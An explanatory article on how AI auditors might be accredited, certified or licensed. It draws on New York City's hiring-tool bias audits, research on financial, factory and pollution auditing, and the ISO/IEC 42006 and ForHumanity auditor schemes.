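# Accrediting and Professionalizing AI Auditors

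## What does it mean to accredit an AI auditor, and what problem should it solve?

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation's actions or properties, evaluating it and communicating the result to the people concerned. Consultancies, specialist start-ups and non-profits now do this work professionally, and US state laws passed in 2026 require or regulate it. Accrediting or professionalizing auditors means setting conditions on who may do the work, or at least on who may claim to be good at it.

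The argument for such conditions starts with the fact that people who read an audit report usually cannot tell how careful the audit was. A job applicant, a hospital buying diagnostic software or an official in a regulator's office gets a few pages of results and a conclusion. They do not see which data the auditor received, which tests the auditor skipped, or what the client asked to leave out. They would have to repeat the audit to find out, and few of them have access to the system. A careless audit can also produce the same table of results as a careful one. Economists call such a service a credence good, because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it; car repair is the usual example. Readers therefore rely on who did the audit, what rules the auditor had to follow, and what happens to the auditor if the audit is wrong. The company that pays for the audit has little reason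 to buy a careful one if readers cannot tell the difference.

Researchers on financial auditing define audit quality as the chance that an auditor both finds a breach and reports it. Finding a breach takes competence, and reporting it takes some independence from people who would rather not hear about it. An exam can test competence, but it does little to make an auditor independent.

### Who audits whom

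In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products, as an in-house AI ethics team does. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, examines a supplier. For example, a city might test a facial recognition system for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the developer nor its contractual customer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives two quite different examples of third-party audits: the US Food and Drug Administration's examination of a medical AI tool before it goes on sale, and an assessment by the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, engaged by Facebook, of the human rights impact of Facebook's entry into Myanmar. Unlike a manufacturer whose product the FDA examines, Facebook chose its assessor.

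The term "third-party" guarantees less independence than it seems to, and related terms are also used inconsistently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which, read literally, includes a colleague from another department. It reserves "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually after deployment, and uses "assurance" for a broader examination that includes the process behind those outcomes. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that loose terms leave people expecting different things from the same exercise. She suggests asking whether the company controls which systems the auditor sees, what questions the auditor may ask, and whether anyone publishes the answers.

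### Four instruments that people confuse

The vocabulary for approving auditors is no tidier. Four separate instruments tend to travel under the one word "accredited".

| Instrument | Who grants it | Who holds it | What the holder has shown | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, often one per country with government backing | An organisation that audits, tests or certifies | Competence and impartiality in a named kind of work | The UK Accreditation Service approves a firm that certifies quality management |
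| Personal certification | A professional association or training body | An individual | That they met set requirements, usually training and an exam | The Certified Information Systems Auditor credential |
| Licensing | The state, or a board acting for it | A person or a firm | Whatever the law demands before it lets them work at all | US states license certified public accountants |
| Registration | Whoever keeps the official list | A person or a firm | Sometimes competence, sometimes only a form and a fee | California's register of data brokers |

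An individual who passes an exam may work for a firm with no second reviewer and no rule on conflicts of interest, and the exam result would not reveal this. A firm with excellent procedures may still assign a novice to an audit. Of the four instruments, only a licence by its nature prevents those without it from doing the work. Lawmakers can also combine the instruments, for instance by opening a public register only to accredited firms.

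In the strict sense, accreditation is given by an accreditation body to a certification body, which is an organisation that audits others against a standard and issues certificates. The accreditation body reads the certifier's procedures, checks some of its files, and watches its auditors at work. If satisfied, it accredits the certifier for a stated scope and repeats these checks at intervals. The certifier sends its auditors to the organisation under examination, called the auditee, and issues a certificate if what they find meets the standard. A customer, regulator or member of the public who reads the certificate can then check whether the certifier is accredited for that kind of work.

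Accreditation lets the reader trust one national body instead of judging hundreds of auditors. But the accreditation body examines the certifier and never the auditee's AI, so the reader's confidence in the AI still depends on what the certifier's staff did during the audit. The auditee also pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body, so each is paid by the organization it assesses. For AI, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC now have a specific standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006.

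ISO uses "accreditation" for bodies and "certification" for people, products or management systems. Raji and colleagues use the terms more loosely, listing both as examples of rules on auditor qualifications, so "accreditation" in their paper does not necessarily imply the whole ISO chain.

### New York City requires an audit and leaves the auditor open

New York City has already tried requiring audits without any of the four instruments. The City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion and weighs heavily in the decision. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

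Most of the required audit is arithmetic. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and race category that the tool advances, then divides it by the share for the category with the highest share to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio under 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York set no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can still comply with the local law by posting the number, though other discrimination laws continue to apply.

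The law calls for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which in practice means an outside expert with no financial stake in the tool or the employer. It requires no exam, accreditation or licence, and the city keeps no list of auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

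Auditors filled the gap in their own ways. Lam and colleagues (2024), who have published audit reports under the law, thought the ratio alone was insufficient. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds their criteria for governance and risk assessment. This probably makes for a better audit, but it also means that two employers can each post a "bias audit" after buying quite different examinations, and a job seeker can't tell which is which. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law and found wide disagreement over what makes an auditor legitimate. People calling themselves auditors were playing four different roles and offering different services in each. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools.

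Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the audit reports and candidate notices required by the law, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city. These are not rates of law-breaking, because employers decide for themselves whether their software weighs heavily enough in their decisions to fall under the law. An outsider who finds nothing therefore cannot tell a violation from an exemption, a situation the paper calls "null compliance." Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

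Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine fell below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. Wright and colleagues doubt that the tools are that good, and interviews with auditors support their doubt. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and some believed that many or most tools on the market fail the test. Employers have a clear motive to withhold poor results, because the city's fines are at most $1,500 a day per violation, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

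Gerchick and colleagues later reviewed every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found missing demographic data, opaque pooling of results, problematic use of "test data", and measures that did not match how employers use the tools. Missing data can change the result. In the worked case, suppose 20 more women applied without stating their sex and none advanced. The women's rate falls from 40 in 100 to 40 in 120, and their impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. Real gaps will rarely be that lopsided, but Gerchick and colleagues conclude that, after allowing for missing data, the tools could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule. Pooling results across all jobs can similarly hide a bad ratio in a single job. A Stanford study, covered in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), found that hiring tools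 can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the latest official review of the law's enforcement, which the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and three quarters of test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line never reached the department. Job applicants can't be expected to find the problems in these audits when the agency that enforces the law missed most of them.

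The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the department contacts them.

Better-qualified auditors would have solved only some of these problems. Employers would still decide whether the law covers them, could still withhold a bad result, and would still not have to meet a minimum ratio, because the law allows all of this. A qualification could improve the audit itself by making auditors more likely to notice that a fifth of the records lack a race entry, refuse to pool unlike jobs, and know when test data cannot stand in for real applicants. Common standards would also let readers assume that two documents with the same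 title contain roughly the same thing.

### What would an AI auditor need to know?

Hiring audits are a simple case because the city prescribed the formula. Nobody has a formula for general-purpose models, and it is less obvious what an auditor's exam should test. The most useful guide is the work of Jakob Mökander, much of which he wrote at the Oxford Internet Institute. *Auditing large language models* leaves who should audit outside its scope, but it sets out what to audit and when, and one can infer from that the skills an auditor needs.

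Large language models are hard to audit because one company trains the model and many others then adapt it, for uses the first company may never have thought of. Auditors who examine a finished product are too late to change the model, and they cannot cover every product by examining the model alone. Mökander and colleagues therefore propose three layers of auditing.

A governance audit examines the company that designs and distributes the model. The auditor might ask who has the authority to stop a release if testers find a serious flaw a week before launch, and whether anyone has ever used that authority. To find out, the auditor has to interview people, read minutes and organisation charts, and recognise procedures that exist only on paper. Experienced financial or quality auditors already have most of these skills, even if they have never trained a model.

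A model audit takes place after initial training and before release. A typical test would measure how often the model reveals personal data from its training text when someone tries to extract it. The auditor needs enough machine-learning engineering and statistics to design these attacks and to recognise that a low leak rate may only mean the attacks were weak.

An application audit examines one product built on the model. For example, it might test whether a résumé screener ranks equally qualified women lower for a particular employer's vacancies. That requires knowledge of employment law and some knowledge of how recruiters use the ranking, as well as statistical analysis. New York's bias audits are a narrow form of application audit.

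Each audit should also use the findings from the layer before it. If a model audit shows that the system handles some dialects badly, whoever audits a call-centre product built on it should test for that. According to Kim and colleagues, Mökander has argued elsewhere that research on auditing organisations and research on auditing technology are both flourishing, but with little dialogue between them. Training courses that grow out of one of those literatures will probably neglect the other.

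His fieldwork suggests that the organisational side of auditing is the harder one, at least in a big company. He and Luciano Floridi followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI against ethical principles, known as an ethics-based audit. Most earlier research had concentrated on metrics and tools. AstraZeneca's main difficulties were familiar organisational ones: getting decentralised units to follow the same standard, deciding what was in scope, winning staff support, and measuring whether the audit had changed anything. This was a single company that had agreed to be audited, so the study cannot show what an auditor would face at a reluctant developer. It does suggest that an auditor with only technical training would have struggled for much of the year.

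Mökander and his co-authors treat auditing as one governance mechanism among several, and wrote in 2023 that empirical research had yet to establish whether such mechanisms work. They accept that it is hard to judge a model's risks apart from the setting where people will use it, which limits what even an expert model auditor can certify. They also leave open how to ensure that anyone acts on an audit's findings.

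A single credential is unlikely to cover all three layers. An exam broad enough to span board procedures, extraction attacks and employment law would have to be shallow in each, and someone who passed on the strength of the governance questions could then sign model audits. Relatedly, Bogen argues against confining assessment to people with technical expertise. One alternative is to certify individuals for a named layer. Another is to accredit firms, since a firm can put a lawyer, an engineer and a process auditor on the same job, and an accreditation body can check that it does. Either way, the certificate would have to include the scope, because a reader who sees only "accredited AI auditor" cannot tell whether the holder has ever tested a model.

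## What does the record of financial auditing and other inspections show?

New York wrote its audit rules largely from scratch, although private auditors have checked toys, factories and company accounts for decades and researchers have studied how well they do it. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, brings together much of this research and compares 13 audit systems, most of them American, on five design features.

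The first feature is how a system chooses whom to audit and for what. US law, for instance, requires a laboratory test of every children's toy, while the aviation regulator's audit office acts on whistleblowers' reports. The second is independence, above all who picks and pays the auditor. The third is the auditor's privileges, such as a right to enter premises and read records. The fourth is professionalization, meaning rules on audit methods and on auditors' qualifications, including accreditation. The fifth is what must follow an audit, such as publication of the results. Credentials for auditors therefore address only part of the fourth feature.

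Ten of the 13 systems are third-party. In six of these, the audited company picks and pays a private auditor. These six cover toys, organic food, medical devices, telecommunications equipment, greenhouse gas reports in California, and the accounts of public companies. All six require an official body to accredit, certify or otherwise recognise the auditor first. In the other four, government staff do the work and no accreditation applies. Lawmakers seem to treat official approval as the condition for letting companies choose their own auditor. But the fact that accreditation is common doesn't show that it is effective. Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may work no differently from a company checking itself if the company also sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and little happens after the audit.

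### Finding a breach and reporting it

The two-part definition of audit quality, finding a breach and reporting it, goes back to DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), which treats it as a probability judged by the market. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. The probability of both things happening is a product:

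audit quality = chance of finding a breach × chance of reporting it once found

The numbers below are invented, to illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Auditor | Chance of finding | Chance of reporting once found | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Better training only | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Better incentives only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

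Training adds 0.09 when the auditor reports three breaches in ten, and 0.27 when the auditor reports nine in ten. So the same exam or course adds three times as much where auditors have good reasons to report what they find.

DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more honest, because a firm with many clients has more business to lose if it is caught being lenient with one. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, found parts of this argument vague, particularly the link between what a firm stands to lose and its chance of discovering a breach. The formula also simplifies the work, because an auditor who does not intend to report a breach has little reason to look for one. Bad incentives can therefore lower both the chance of discovering a breach and the chance of reporting it.

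### Training helps, and the evidence on licences is weaker

The best evidence on training comes from restaurant kitchens. In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, Ho and Elias (2019) describe a trial they led in King County, the area around Seattle. Elias managed the county's food programme, and Ho also co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*. For four months, a randomly chosen half of the county's food inspectors spent one day a week inspecting alongside a colleague. The two scored the same kitchen separately and then compared results. In 60 percent of these inspections, they cited major violations differently, even when they saw identical conditions and agreed about the risks to food.

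The county then wrote standards for common violations that inspectors had been scoring inconsistently, and trained its staff to apply them. The programme raised the number of violations detected by 17 to 19 percent and made inspectors more consistent, although large differences between them remained. Some of the increase was probably due to inspectors reporting more of the violations they noticed, rather than noticing more. According to Stanford Lawyer, the law school's magazine, the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

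King County's restaurant inspectors work for the government, so restaurants were not paying them to be lenient. They still seem to have become more lenient when the county began posting ratings at restaurants. Inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but an independent team that gave the restaurants no reports saw no matching improvement in the kitchens. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings caused the leniency. A public certificate for AI systems would probably have a similar effect on auditors.

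Private auditors of factories show a comparable effect of training. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions by one large auditing firm, covering nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Audit teams with less experience or less in-house training in audit skills reported fewer violations. So did all-male teams, teams with a member who had audited the factory before, and teams paid by the supplier instead of the buyer. The study relies on violations that auditors reported, so a low count could in principle mean a cleaner factory, and it lacks the random assignment of the Seattle trial. It covers both halves of the formula, and both seem to matter. The paper also describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified to SA8000, a well-regarded standard for working conditions that forbids locked emergency exits.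 A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

In both studies the training was practical and close to the job. Formal entry requirements have a poorer record. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, studied a rule that raised the education needed to become a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) in the US from 120 to 150 semester hours, which adds roughly a fifth year of college. States adopted it at different times, beginning with Florida in 1983, so he could compare states with and without it. The rule cut the number of first-time exam takers by 15 percent. The number fell among strong candidates, who passed all four parts in one sitting, as well as among weak ones.

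Barrios then followed the careers of more than 23,000 CPAs through their online résumés. Those who qualified under the stricter rule did not get promoted faster, stay longer at their firms or write better job descriptions. These are indirect measures of an accountant's ability, and Barrios cautions that finding no gain does not prove there was none. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Reducing a Barrier to Entry* found that lowering the requirement to 120 hours was associated with about 25 percent more first-time candidates and no change in exam scores.

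The extra hours did not have to be in accounting, which may explain much of the result. Both studies also concern stricter or looser requirements in a profession that already had an exam, so they provide little evidence about what a first exam would do in a field without one, such as AI auditing. Raji and colleagues find the wider research on licensing mixed too. For example, stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average dental health, and studies of teacher licensing have conflicting results.

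### Certified auditors in Gujarat misreported pollution

The Indian state of Gujarat had qualified auditors and rules to keep them independent. Since 1996, its more polluting factories have had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards. Factories could hire only auditors certified by the state regulator, so the certificate was in effect a licence. Each four-person team needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew its certificate every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate.

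The factories still chose and paid the auditors. Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements and found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just under it, but the engineers found 59 percent of plants above it. Some auditors had probably not measured anything. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000.

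Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for a new arrangement. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also received higher pay.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from roughly 29 readings in 100 to 5. Several audit firms worked under the old and new arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution under the new rules, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

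The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses as a package, so it cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests they contributed, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. With rechecks alone, for instance, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire. The regulator in Gujarat could also cut off a plant's electricity and sometimes did, so accurate reports had consequences that many AI audits lack.

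Other markets also reward leniency. Research reviewed by Raji and colleagues found that car owners who can choose where to take an emissions test favour lenient garages, and that garages with more to sell their customers pass more cars that should fail. Familiarity is harder to regulate, because auditors who return to a client tend to be gentler but also understand its business better. Research on forcing auditors to rotate has had mixed results, and Gujarat's three-year limit evidently did not keep its auditors honest.

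An AI company can limit both what its auditor finds and what the public hears. HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates from interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The audit covered the documentation of one HireVue assessment and included no independent test of its data or models. HireVue handled publicity for the results and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report. In terms of DeAngelo's formula, the narrow scope lowered the chance of finding a problem, and HireVue's control of publication lowered the chance that outsiders would hear of one. Requiring ORCAA's staff to pass an exam would not have changed the terms of the contract.

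### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

Financial auditors in the US were licensed and had long-established standards when the profession's best-known failure happened. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. Andersen earned consulting fees from Enron as well as audit fees and feared losing a lucrative client. It was also one of the largest audit firms in the world, the kind DeAngelo had expected to protect its reputation most carefully. Andersen collapsed afterwards, so the penalty she described was real, but the threat of it did not prevent the failure.

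Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work, and investigates and fines them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of mandatory rotation of audit firms, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

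Inspection seems to have improved financial audits. Raji and colleagues cite research by DeFond and Lennox, who found that inspection raised audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. In another study they cite, auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors, typically of foreign companies, whom it could not. That comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups may differ in other ways. In a doctoral essay with Angela Pettinicchio, Mert also found that companies prefer auditors with better inspection results. Car owners do the opposite, perhaps because they only need to pass the inspection, while public companies also have to convince investors.

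In 2024, after two decades of inspections, the PCAOB's chair called a deficiency rate of 46 percent "unacceptably high", and US senators used stronger language. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless finds that auditors' opinions are extremely accurate. Material misstatements seem to be getting rarer, and the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements, in which companies correct their accounts, is about 0.025 percent of the market's annual average value.

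Both findings can be true, because a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion, and the accounts may still be right. Inspectors see the checks an auditor skipped, while restatements show only the errors that somebody later discovered and corrected. For a new field, the inspection figure is probably the better warning, because it shows how often trained, licensed auditors skip checks even when they know that someone may look at their files.

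### What carries over to AI?

The financial model appeals to people who design AI audits, and the non-profit ForHumanity bases its scheme on it. But an accountant examines a defined object, a set of financial statements for a given year, against accounting rules that the profession has settled over decades, and a breach is a departure from those rules. Raji and colleagues point out that AI auditors have no comparable agreement on what a good audit includes or who is qualified to do one. Until someone defines a breach for AI audits, DeAngelo's "chance of finding" one has no clear meaning, and an accreditor cannot easily check whether an auditor is good at finding breaches.

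AI systems also keep changing, which makes them hard to certify. The UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit notes in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that more detailed certificates generally last for less time. Researchers on financial auditing can also use restatements as a record of failed audits, but AI has no comparable record. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting AI incidents, mainly to help choose audit targets. Such a system could also show which auditors had approved systems that later caused harm.

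A partial remedy is to ask narrower questions. Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether an advertising platform violates the disparate treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act, rather than "Is there bias?" The narrower question has a legal standard and a body of cases, so two competent auditors would have a reasonable chance of agreeing on the answer.

They recommend training, common standards and accreditation for auditors. They prefer accreditation to state licensing for three reasons. Demand for AI audits will probably grow quickly, and licensing reduces the supply of auditors. Government agencies lack the staff and expertise to inspect AI themselves. Accreditation also still allows a regulator to supervise.

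Only the supply argument favours accreditation over licensing. A shortage of government inspectors is a reason to use private auditors, whether licensed or accredited, and the PCAOB shows that a public body can supervise licensed auditors well. Barrios's results support the worry that licensing reduces the supply of auditors, but a demanding accreditation scheme would also keep people out. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit wants requirements that ensure competence and impartiality without shutting out start-ups. Raji and colleagues write that the literature strongly supports accreditation, but most of the studies they cite measure the effects of training, clear standards or inspection, and the evidence from Gujarat is a reason not to rely on official approval alone.

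After Belgium moved its financial auditors towards stricter rules, they made fewer errors and became more independent, perhaps because a firm rule is harder for a client to argue with. But Raji and colleagues also cite work suggesting that very detailed standards breed a "compliance mentality", in which auditors lose the incentive to develop skill and do badly on cases the standards don't cover. This risk is considerable for AI, since new systems regularly fail in ways that existing checklists don't cover. New York's formula for hiring tools has the same weakness, because an auditor can calculate every ratio correctly without asking whether the tool predicts job performance.

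To address incentives, Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board for AI, inside a public agency or as a separate public interest institution. It could set the expected scope of audits, discipline auditors, require them to rotate, and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. They also see significant benefits in letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. This part of the proposal goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley and is closer to what worked in Gujarat. It would need funding, and companies would lose the right to choose who examines their systems, so they will probably resist it more than an exam for auditors.

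The board would also vet auditors before they get access to a company's systems. Some proposals reserve access for academic researchers. Raji and colleagues would open certification to journalists, law firms and public interest groups, because academics tend to choose questions that are new to their field and may neglect what matters to the people affected. Outsiders have found problems that official testers missed. The US standards agency NIST had tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It measured them in 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white people.

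Such outsiders now work at legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its political advertising, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. Under the proposal, professional standards would help limit auditors' legal liability, and an auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor or broke security rules could lose the credential. For a journalist or a small non-profit, the legal protection may matter more than having a certificate to prove their skill.

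## How do ISO/IEC 42006 and ForHumanity qualify auditors, and what do their certificates prove?

Two schemes already qualify AI auditors without a public oversight board. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard, sets conditions for firms that certify how an organisation manages its AI. The non-profit ForHumanity writes audit criteria for particular AI systems, and trains and examines the people who apply them.

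### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, which contains the general rules for firms that certify management systems of any kind, with rules for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it builds, sells or uses.

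The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, lists the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 together. A certifier seeking accreditation writes beside each clause where its own procedures cover it, and the board's assessors mark yes or no.

Under 42006, an auditor needs education or training equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. The auditor also needs 24 hours of training and, within the past five years, either ten days of auditing or three complete audits. All of this auditing can be in other fields, such as quality management. A team leader needs experience of at least three audits under someone who knows AI management systems well, but for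 up to two years after 2025, three information security audits are enough instead. So a person can currently, in principle, lead an AI management audit without having taken part in one.

The team as a whole must also understand the client's kind of AI (language processing, for instance), its use (such as fraud detection), and the methods for assessing risk, bias and data quality. It must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. But 42006 sets no common exam, and each certifier decides how deep its auditors' knowledge must be.

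To prevent conflicts of interest, 17021-1 already bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that the ban covers AI, information security, data protection and risk management for 42001 clients. For example, a certifier cannot act as its client's outside data protection officer or carry out the client's internal audits under another name. It may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a particular fix. It also may not subcontract the audit to another firm. NABCB lists a two-year wait as the recognised remedy when a certifier's employee has previously advised the client.

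These rules would have barred the kind of consulting that Arthur Andersen did for Enron. But they let the client choose and pay its certifier, agree on the audit dates in advance, and object to individual members of the audit team.

The standard also has a binding annex on how long an audit must take. In the final draft from ISO (2025), the calculation starts from the number of people who work on the client's AI over its life cycle, then adjusts for other factors. The certifier can divide the resulting days among its team but cannot reduce the total. This makes it harder to win clients by offering a cheap, hurried audit, which was a problem in Gujarat. Headcount is only a rough guide, though, since a dozen engineers can run a system that screens millions of people.

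The audit has two stages. Auditors first read the client's documents and judge whether the client is ready. They then interview staff, observe work and sample records to see whether the client follows its own policies. A client that wants to withhold source code or raw data must tell the certifier beforehand. If the certifier decides it cannot audit properly without them, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

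People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify. The client must correct any major failing before certification, but the certifier can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. Auditors return at least once a year, and in the third year they reassess the whole system.

### One certificate, from accreditor to client

In November 2025, the large British certifier BSI (2025) announced that it was the first body to gain accreditation for 42001 from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). It already held accreditation from the Dutch equivalent, the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA). Both accreditors examine BSI's own competence, its impartiality and the consistency of its work. The framework for assessing UK certifiers that want to certify AI management systems is 42006, according to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) by ICAEW, the accountants'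 institute for England and Wales.

Suppose a company that sells diagnostic software hires BSI. The company's policy requires engineers to test each new version on patients of every age group and a named manager to approve the release. BSI's auditors would request the test records and approvals, and ask the manager what happened after the last bad result. They would also check whether the company's risk assessment fits what the software does. The standard does not require them to rerun the tests.

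If BSI is satisfied, it issues a certificate that states its scope and the version of the company's "statement of applicability", the list of controls the company has adopted. The company may then advertise a certified AI management system, but it may not put the certification mark on the software. The certificate must include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Under the general rules for certifiers, such an audit is not a check of legal compliance.

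The certificate therefore shows that an outside firm examined how the company manages its AI and found that the arrangements met the standard. It does not show that a given model is safe, because a certified developer could still release a dangerous model if its tests missed the danger or its own policy allowed the risk. Mökander and colleagues distinguish audits of governance, models and applications. This is a governance audit, so the model and its applications would need separate audits.

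Certifiers' publicity makes this limit less clear. BSI describes certification as demonstrating that clients' AI systems "are developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically", which a customer could easily take as a judgment of the systems themselves. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a certificate covering four AI services, including Bedrock, and reported in November 2025 that its first yearly follow-up audit had produced no findings. That result applies to the management system and does not rate the models that customers use through Bedrock.

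AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, eight months before ISO published 42006. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for 42001 in September 2024. The earliest certifiers therefore qualified before the AI-specific rules were final. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* now lists 42006 among its requirements, along with one of ANAB's own rules.

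The number of accredited certifiers is still growing. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four as of 10 September. In the US, ANAB accredited ControlCase in August (ControlCase, 2026). Adding up the national lists would overstate the total, because a firm can appear on several. BSI has been on three since March 2026, when ANAB accredited it too (BSI, 2026).

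These accreditations all cover one kind of work. ICAEW warns that people sometimes mistake 42006 for a general AI audit standard. An accredited firm has not shown that it can calculate impact ratios for a New York hiring tool or test whether a model leaks personal data.

### ForHumanity examines the individual

ForHumanity starts with the auditor and the particular system. Under its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), ForHumanity writes the criteria, drawing on more than 1,500 contributors. Certification bodies carry out the audits, and consultants called pre-audit service providers help clients prepare. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies, and governments approve the criteria and enforce the law.

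A firm may not both advise and audit the same client within 12 months, half the period the ISO rules require. The manual also forbids consultants and auditors from repeatedly referring clients to each other, because they could grow too comfortable with each other's work.

Only a ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA) may conduct these audits. Candidates take a foundation course and at least one specialist course, such as those on the EU's AI Act or New York's bias audits. Each recorded lecture has a quiz, typically of ten questions. Candidates who score at least 70 percent on all the quizzes may sit a supervised, closed-book exam. Those who pass agree to a code of ethics and to continuing education.

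The manual requires no degree and no audit experience, although ForHumanity imagines adding degrees and apprenticeships later. An FHCA has therefore shown that they know the criteria and the audit process, but may never have audited a reluctant company. The training that worked in King County's kitchens was mostly practice alongside colleagues, which lectures and quizzes do not provide.

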